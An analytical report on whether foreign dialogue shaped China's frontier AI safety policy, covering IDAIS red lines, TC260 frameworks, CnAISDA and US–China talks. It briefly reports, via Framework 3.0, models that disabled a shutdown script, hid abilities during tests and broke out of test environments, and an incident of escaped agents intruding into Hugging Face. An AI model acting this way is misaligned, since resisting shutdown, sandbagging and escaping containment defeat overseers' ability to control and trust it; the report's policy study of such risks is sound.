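# Has international dialogue shaped China's view of frontier AI safety?

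## What does China officially say about frontier AI risk, and does it mean safety or security?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from these systems, mainly from helping people carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Leading AI scientists in Western countries warned of these dangers for years while it was unclear whether anyone in Beijing shared their concern. Since 2021, Chinese scientists, officials and companies have spoken about the dangers more often. They have also met foreign counterparts in scientific dialogues, think-tank talks, AI summits and government negotiations during that time. Analysts disagree about whether these contacts changed Beijing's view or whether domestic aims explain it.

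It is hard to tell whether dialogue has influenced China because Chinese leaders draft policy in private. Outsiders see the finished texts but not the drafts or the arguments over them, so any claim either way is an inference from public evidence. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, that Xi Jinping has given some of his fullest speeches on AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, and that the public has seen only summaries.

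Influence could show at three levels. Officials can change their words, for instance by taking up the phrase "loss of control". The state can change its institutions, by setting up a body to test models for frontier risks. Or it can change binding rules and conduct, so that a company must act differently before releasing a model. Official language is the easiest of these to change, so a new phrase in a speech is poor evidence of a new rule.

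Four tests help decide whether foreigners had a part in any such change. The first is timing, since a change that came before a contact cannot be its result. The second is borrowed wording, which shows that Chinese drafters knew foreign work, though they may have read it without meeting anyone. The third, which gives better evidence, is whether a named person took part in a dialogue and then advised on the text. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the state listens to its experts. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, argues that senior Chinese scientists often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more sceptical and says that much of the academic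 debate seems to have had little influence on policymaking. The last and hardest test is whether the change would have happened without foreign contact.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", and only context can show which one a writer means. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean stopping models from helping terrorists, protecting servers from hackers, or content security, which is keeping AI output within political and social limits set by the Chinese state. In a July 2026 speech, Xi asked how people can guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), uses "security", while the bilingual text from Sinocism, a newsletter on China, uses "safety". Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context is unclear.

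### The record from 2021 to 2024

For years senior leaders had wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks this slogan was about national security and sovereign control over the technology. He finds the first hint of a different concern in the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in September 2021. One of the six norms was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not binding, came from a single ministry, and did not necessarily express the leadership's view. In 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued binding rules that required "safety/security evaluations" of recommendation algorithms and deepfake services, largely to stop the spread of politically sensitive content.

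The Norms date from 2021, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of senior Chinese and foreign scientists, began only in October 2023. IDAIS therefore cannot be the source of the phrase about human control, though foreign writing could be. Also in 2021, Wen Gao, a laboratory director who has briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human thinking. Gao and his co-authors argued that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan observes that researchers around the world had already been debating such arguments.

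In October 2023 Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of diplomatic principles that included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The idea now had the top leader's endorsement. His wording was very close to that of the 2021 Norms, so the nearest source for it is Chinese.

The party leadership addressed AI again in July 2024, at the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy. The official English translation of its decision calls for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". A plenum decision has far more authority than a ministry's ethical norms, but the clause names neither a risk nor an agency, and the meaning of *anquan*, translated here as "safety", is disputed.

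Two months later the standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, published the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0. In the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), the preface presents the document as a way to implement Xi's Initiative. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the framework contains the regulator's first explicit loss-of-control scenario. The drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

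### 2025: more detail, and a ranking

In January 2025 one of China's seven most senior officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that reports on Chinese AI safety to foreign readers and takes part in some of the dialogues. Also that January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Afterwards, according to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Beijing put more weight on AI as a source of economic growth and also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks.

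The scientist Zheng Nanning tutored the Politburo at a study session on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that three months later, at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. Whether he told the Politburo the same thing is not public, so the session shows only that the leaders heard from someone who later voiced this concern.

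The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out at the same conference. Its 13 proposals include shared safety-testing platforms whose results countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing threat information, and emergency response. The plan was issued in the conference's name rather than directly by the central government. Concordia AI could not identify a government body responsible for carrying it out.

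TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published Framework 2.0 in September 2025, with contributors from universities, state laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is the most useful text of that year for comparing Chinese and foreign lists of risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it and stress that it is not a binding regulation.

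Some of these risks also appear in foreign safety policies. The drafters fear that extremists could learn from AI systems how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and they propose keeping sensitive data on those subjects out of training. They also fear that AI could escape human control, and propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They warn that criminals could turn open-source models into malicious ones. Other entries fall outside frontier risk as defined above: falling demand for traditional labour, the erosion of people's capacity for independent study, emotional dependence on human-like chatbots and, above all, "information content risks". Even the entries that match foreign policies need careful reading, because the drafters use "loss of control" for the spread of weapons knowledge as well as for AI that escapes its operators.

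A Chinese expert told China Daily that Framework 2.0 was "further aligning with international norms" and responded to shared concepts such as trustworthy AI, openly acknowledging that it borrowed vocabulary. Sheehan and Singer nonetheless conclude that the framework mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They point out that the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly. Version 1.0 had also led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. The standards from that plan that had taken effect by October 2025 dealt with the labelling of AI-generated content.

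The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry with a central role in standards and model testing, treats loss of control as a serious risk but not an urgent one. Its November 2025 report, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Loss of control over human-level AI gets a "medium-low priority" because CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely soon. Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries rank higher, at medium. CAICT's researchers still want long-term monitoring of loss of control. The 58-page report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse. It also observes that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

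CAICT's staff know the foreign literature. Jeffrey Ding, who translated part of a 2025 CAICT report for his newsletter ChinAI, found citations of German research on jailbreaks, the Stanford AI Index and an international list of language-model vulnerabilities. The staff could have learned about all of these by reading, without talking to anyone abroad.

The central government addressed AI risk more narrowly that month. In a white paper on arms control, it called risks involving both AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but the paper's biological, nuclear and cyber sections do not mention risks from AI.

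### 2026: Xi, the regulators and the security minister

In February 2026 CAICT added a "frontier safety" category to its model tests, covering deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. On 20 March TC260 set up an AI Safety Working Group under Zhou Bowen, director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for work towards international recognition of test results. TC260's priorities for the year, released on 4 April, were grading of AI applications, a measure of companies' security capability, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The work on agents and guardrails is relevant to loss of control, but no item mentions loss of control or weapons. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of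 the year also covered only some of the risks in its new category.

In his WAIC keynote on 17 July, Xi called for serious attention to the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that is "always under human control". In the same passage he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, identifies the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) as a risk specific to AI, though the phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the foreign ministry's English readout. She doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) in the way that foreign researchers do. "Control" in Chinese policy has also meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. Her best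 evidence to the contrary is the word "inherent", which may refer to flaws in the models themselves.

Official statements in September show how much the emphasis varies from one office to another. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that on 1 September a CAC official, Wang Lihong, listed five AI risks. The second was that leaps in model capability had brought extreme loss-of-control risk into view. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published six risks. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists them as threats to political security, stronger cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, technological monopoly, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not among the headings. The item on cyberattacks overlaps with frontier risk, but Chen's examples are two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber,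 and the danger he describes is to China's critical infrastructure. He uses *anquan* in the sense of security, as a security minister would be expected to.

The third statement came a day later. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and calls for agreed norms on catastrophic risks. Citing "industry reports", it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities once they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The last case resembles an incident mentioned in The Straits Times, in which escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July. If that was the source, news of a foreign incident reached a Chinese policy text in about two months without the need for a dialogue. The framework also counts foreign export controls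 as a safety/security risk to the supply chain and calls innovation the "first priority".

Later that month, Xi used the phrase about human control with Donald Trump and proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese readout cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

### Two readings of *anquan*

Sheehan and Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, reach different conclusions about what the word means because they start from different documents.

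Sheehan infers the meaning of the Third Plenum clause from its placement. It appears in the decision's part on national security, under "public security governance", in a passage that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and monitoring for biological threats. A separate section briefly mentions AI-generated content. He concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, not content. The placement is stronger evidence that they did not mean content than that they meant large-scale threats. The clause comes immediately after one on cybersecurity, so its position alone cannot show whether the drafters were thinking of runaway AI, hacked systems or something else. Official commentary did not settle the matter. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety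 technology" for large models.

Colville's article for the China Media Project starts from a standard that the CAC released in March 2025 and took effect that November. The standard requires developers to guard against 31 risks and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability". One set of sample questions, written partly by a body central to drafting the standard, treats the preservation of Uyghur culture as a matter of national unity. When Colville's team asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two gave only statements about government policy, and the third recommended some but also praised official efforts.

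Colville's evidence covers rules and conduct, which Sheehan's does not. A company must file its model with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch the model in China, so the question bank affects what products do. Colville names Sheehan among those who see too much convergence with Western concerns. He also argues that the standard probably shows what Chinese companies meant by "AI safety and security" in a voluntary pledge of December 2024, since 10 of the 17 signatories had helped draft the standard. This argument is weaker, because a company can work on a content standard and also worry about biological weapons, and Colville accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones.

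Both men can be right, because they rely on different documents. The plenum clause shows that China's leaders place AI among large public dangers, and the standard shows what the regulator checks. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of politically sensitive content has been "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. Whether the newer concerns will also lead to binding rules is still in dispute.

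So far they have made little progress there. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a passage on AI but created no new duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The closest measure is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and leave the final decision with the user.

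## Who has been talking to whom, and what came of the talks?

Chinese and foreign experts met often before 2024, but they seldom discussed frontier risk. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight unofficial or semi-official China–Western dialogues on AI since 2022, only two of which focused on frontier safety. China and the US alone had at least forty such dialogues on all subjects during that time. In diplomacy, Track I talks are between governments, while Track II talks are unofficial and involve experts who may have influence with their governments. Most participants in the Track II talks on AI were foreign-policy and military specialists, and fewer were scientists or company staff.

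### The scientists: IDAIS

The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the UK's AI summit at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened it with two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, also a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu. Russell's research centre, CHAI, published the meeting's statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The 19 signatories, four of whom worked in China, wanted governments to register powerful models, require outside audits and define red lines, with immediate shutdown for any system that crossed one.

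The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, turned the general idea of red lines into a list. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

1. **Replication or improvement.** No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
2. **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
3. **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
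4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also wanted countries to deny market access to developers from places whose rules failed an international audit.

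The next day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". It names no officials or ministries, and the organisers had an interest in reporting a warm welcome.

Chinese documents from those months give little sign that the meeting changed policy. In February 2024, a month before the meeting, TC260 had finalised a technical document on the security of generative AI. According to Concordia AI, it already mentioned deception, self-replication, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as long-term risks, which covers most of the Beijing list, but it included no concrete measures against them. TC260 then began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard.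 Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng says in *AI Policy in China* that the first draft, in May, left out the long-term risks. TC260 included them again in its governance framework that September. The regulators' experts therefore knew of these dangers before the scientists came to Beijing, and did not treat them consistently afterwards.

Premier Li Qiang also spoke of red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, after the Oxford statement. He could have taken the phrase from the statement, but "red line" is a stock term in Chinese policy, and nothing else connects his remarks to the statement.

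Signatories at the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, proposed that developers show their own governments that a system would not cross lines such as those agreed in Beijing, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They also wanted international agreements on emergency preparedness and more research on how to verify safety claims. The best-known policymaker there was Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organisers reported no session with Chinese officials.

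In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists signed a statement that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Their earlier statements had treated loss of control mainly as a future danger. They met officials again afterwards. According to Concordia AI, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the statement, also had separate meetings with Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Hinton told Long that AI "must remain under human control". The official readouts do not specify which risks were discussed, and Chen's published remarks keep to the usual formula of combining development with safety. IDAIS scientists had thus reached the Politburo level, but there is no public evidence that they changed anyone's mind there.

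The most recent meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Tsinghua AIR, the signatories predict that even non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They want legally binding capability thresholds that trigger testing and delay a model's release. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they recommend keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. China's TC260 had already proposed something similar in its September 2025 framework.

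### Who came back

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have taken part in all five meetings. Yao is dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, and Zhang is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the state. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua dean, has a more direct link to AI policy. He chairs the expert committee that issued the 2021 *Ethical Norms*, which include a clause on human control. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists him as a signatory at the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai meetings. The Norms predate IDAIS, so he already knew the subject before the dialogue began, but it may have given him foreign allies and more detailed proposals.

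Companies took part less consistently. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, signed in Beijing but not in Venice, where the company's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed. Nobody from Zhipu signed in Shanghai. ByteDance's head of research signed only in Beijing. No one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent signed any of the first four statements. The dialogue has therefore had weak ties to several of the companies whose conduct it would most need to change.

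The dialogue series has become more closely connected to state-linked bodies. The Beijing Academy of AI, a government-backed research institute, supplied signatories for the first three statements but not the fourth. The Shanghai AI Lab co-hosted the fourth meeting. Two CAICT staff members signed the statement on deception, including Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute. Seven months later, CAICT added tests for deception and loss of control to its programme.

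This is the best evidence that IDAIS influenced a Chinese institution, because a named participant works for the body that changed its tests. But CAICT had warned in November 2023, long before Wei signed anything, that losing control of large models could be catastrophic. In November 2025, after he had signed, CAICT still gave the risk a medium-low priority. The dialogue may have helped CAICT turn a concern it already had into tests.

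Zhou Bowen, now head of TC260's AI Safety Working Group, also attended the Shanghai meeting. He had proposed his own yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024, a year before the meeting but four months after the Beijing statement. Contacts with state-linked bodies have continued. Xue's institute at Tsinghua reports that in March 2026 IDAIS's organisers met experts there from CAICT and CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (I-AIIG, 2026).

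### Concordia AI: into China or out of it?

Concordia AI published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other attendees at Bletchley. Staff briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

The second edition, in May 2024, found that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before. It identified 11 key research groups, down from 13 in the first edition, because Concordia had adopted stricter criteria. A group now needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually those who guide the work, on at least three relevant papers. The count of papers includes work on watermarks, jailbreaks and ordinary alignment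 methods, which a company may pursue for commercial reasons or to satisfy the censors, so it is a better measure of research activity than of worry about catastrophe.

The same report found little progress on policy. Top leaders were promoting both development and safety/security "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues", and China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in six months. When Premier Li visited the Beijing Academy of AI in March 2024, the only reference to AI safety in the public materials was on a presentation slide. The finding is more credible because the organisation behind the report wants more attention to frontier risk and so had reason to find more progress.

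Concordia AI published a third edition in July 2025, covering May 2024 to June 2025, and a fourth in July 2026. It has also begun testing models itself. According to the titles of its 2026 updates, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, the May update found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and the August update found that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

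All of this carries information out of China, while Concordia's events carry ideas in both directions. Its forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026 brought Bengio together with Zhou and Xue. At the previous year's conference, it co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with two Tsinghua institutes, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups. Ng, a Concordia employee, also helped write the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by Bengio, which came out in January 2025. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign-policy think tank, cited the report in an essay arguing that only China and the US could lead the way to effective governance.

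The clearest example of Concordia bringing foreign ideas into China is the risk management framework it wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab, which resembles those of foreign developers. According to Ng's talk, the official study materials for the Third Plenum, which Xi co-edited, refer approvingly to the EU's AI legislation, the AI safety summits and some American safety standards. People close to the leadership therefore knew about foreign work on AI governance and were willing to cite it. But they cited laws, standards and meetings between governments, which they could have followed without help from Concordia or IDAIS.

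Concordia takes part in the dialogues it reports on, so it is not a neutral observer. Tse signed the Shanghai statement, and Concordia then presented the meeting in its newsletter as a sign of "growing consensus" among leading experts. Readers can check its summaries of official texts against the originals, but not its account of its own meetings, because some, including the 2025 workshop, took place under rules that forbid attributing remarks.

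### Brookings, Tsinghua and the nuclear statement

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Chinese side. She also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, so the two channels are not independent. The participants discuss military uses of AI, work through scenario exercises and have compiled a shared glossary, because negotiators who use a term differently can wrongly believe they agree. Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, two former US officials, described the project in April 2024, a month before the US and Chinese governments held their own talks on AI.

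In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that years of unofficial Track II dialogue made this statement easier for both sides to accept. The dialogue's timing and subject fit, and Fu had the standing to pass ideas to the foreign ministry. But there are two other plausible sources. The US had already adopted the principle for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the agreement to the official talks of May 2024.

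The statement also does not specifically address frontier risk. It would apply equally to a simple automated launch system, and it does not limit the general-purpose models that companies build. Sun Chenghao of CISS has proposed extending it to other nuclear powers and adding detailed procedures for assessing risk.

CISS may have had more influence on a later agreement. It co-hosted the 2025 workshop on crisis coordination, and in an article on 12 May 2026 its deputy director, Xiao Qian, called a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and suggested narrower steps: exchanges on safety tests, scenario exercises, a dialogue on terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. But the US formally proposed the channel, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had also called for incident reporting that week in May.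 By then the idea was common among Chinese experts, so it can't be credited to any single dialogue.

### The governments

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks. China's science ministry, internet regulator and industry ministry had only supporting roles. The American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say that the Geneva meeting stalled, and urge both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts.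 Apart from the nuclear statement in November 2024, nothing followed for two years.

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the freeze. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no agenda. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the critical issues that received "only a light touch" from the presidents.

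Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, one obstacle is that neither government has a structure that brings together the people who can test models and those with authority over security, industry and diplomacy. Shortly before the talks, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies there.

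On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Six days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, Xinhua announced that the countries would hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and would set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*).

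In these agreements, Beijing promised only to talk and to open a line of communication, not to test a model, delay a release or change a rule for Chinese developers. The sharper official language on loss of control that month could not have resulted from the New York meeting, because the internet regulator's warning and TC260's new framework both came out before it. Beijing may have timed them with the summit in mind, but that would be preparation for the talks.

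Before the May summit, Chris McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and argued that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls could change that. The September agreement shows that Beijing will accept a modest safety measure without winning relief from chip controls in the same talks. It does not refute McGuire, since a communication channel requires China to give up little.

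In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the November round of talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the round had not taken place, and no outcome is known. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had explained how serious an incident must be to trigger a warning, who would staff the incident channel, or how a government would respond to an alert.

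## Did foreign models lead to China's safety institute and company pledges?

The government talks have produced little beyond an agreement to keep talking. The best case for foreign influence rests on two steps that Chinese organisations took themselves. In December 2024, seven months after AI companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, 17 Chinese firms signed similar commitments at home. Two months later, a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for risks.

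### How a foreign idea can reach a Chinese regulator

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces each term and requirement in finished Chinese rules back to its origin. Sheehan describes Chinese policymaking as a "policy funnel". An outside event, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi's priorities and party ideology then shape how officials understand it and which answers they rule out. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over solutions, often drawing on foreign debates. The ministries and the internet regulator, the CAC, turn some of the proposals into regulations. Ideas move back and forth between these stages. As of 2023, Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was managing the details of AI rules the way he had managed those of Covid policy.

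Outsiders have changed binding rules in this way. Chinese academics and journalists documented the dangerous conditions of food-delivery workers whose schedules were set by algorithms, and the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms included protections for them. Tencent disliked the word "deepfakes" and popularised "deep synthesis", which regulators adopted in 2022. But both ideas came from inside China. The drafters had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, but it was moving too slowly, so they went ahead without it.

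Some of the people and institutions best placed to give regulators ideas about frontier risk also have foreign contacts. Sheehan names CAICT, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Xue Lan among those with influence, and all three have dealt with IDAIS.

In 2024 Sheehan went further and argued that concern about catastrophic risk had started among elite scientists and that the leadership was beginning to take it seriously. Scientists had become more outspoken after ChatGPT, often alongside foreigners. In an October 2023 paper with Hinton and Bengio, Yao and Xue warned of human extinction and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Clearer official statements followed. The order of events fits Sheehan's thesis but doesn't prove it, because ChatGPT could have alarmed the scientists and the leaders separately.

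Sheehan qualified the claim. He could not tell which risks the leaders had in mind, and he thought they worried at least as much about falling further behind the US. Policy advisers still quoted the party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The scientists also disagreed with one another at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2024, where Wen Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen wanted research to shift urgently towards safety. Sheehan suggested watching for a Chinese body like the British and American safety institutes, which he would count as a strong signal.

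### From Bletchley to CnAISDA

Rishi Sunak's government invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections at home. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a tool of state control and national security, and that nobody could expect it to honour an agreement made at such a summit. Sunak answered that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

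China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and a former AI researcher. It joined 28 other parties in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration imposed no new requirements, so it could not test Truss's prediction about compliance. China's signature did not show that its leaders shared the concern, since Sheehan points out that they also wanted to avoid exclusion from international rule-making.

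The summit's more lasting effect on China may have come from the safety institutes that the UK and the US announced there. Some well-connected Chinese experts began to want one too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents to reconstruct what followed.

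The first known public sign of interest in a Chinese AI safety institute came in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI. Several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the idea. The same month, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". After the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight in July, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions and websites that seemed to be bids to become China's institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". No official announcement followed for months.

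The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. According to Concordia AI, its founding members, which include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, were three universities and research institutes, three state-backed laboratories and two government-affiliated think tanks. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes.

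Singer and colleagues conclude that foreign ideas about AI safety can spread into a very different political system without a formal agreement. They credit "policy entrepreneurs", including Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, who are outside the top leadership and promote an idea until the state takes it up. In their account, Bletchley and similar events made frontier safety a respectable subject, and the entrepreneurs then adapted a foreign type of institution to Chinese politics.

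This is convincing for the institution itself. Chinese experts would hardly have introduced it as "China's version of an AI Safety Institute" without foreign examples, though they might still have founded some safety body. The document they shared at the launch mentions evaluation, research and standard-setting, much the same functions as the UK's institute. It also calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether people could keep advanced AI under control. The Chinese founders kept this original British and American concern after other governments had dropped it, which suggests that they cared about the subject and were not just following a diplomatic trend.

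Much of the evidence that the state may not share their concern comes from the same study. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the UK institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. It did not test models, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues infer that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Their interviews also probably relied on people close to the campaign, who had reason to stress its importance.

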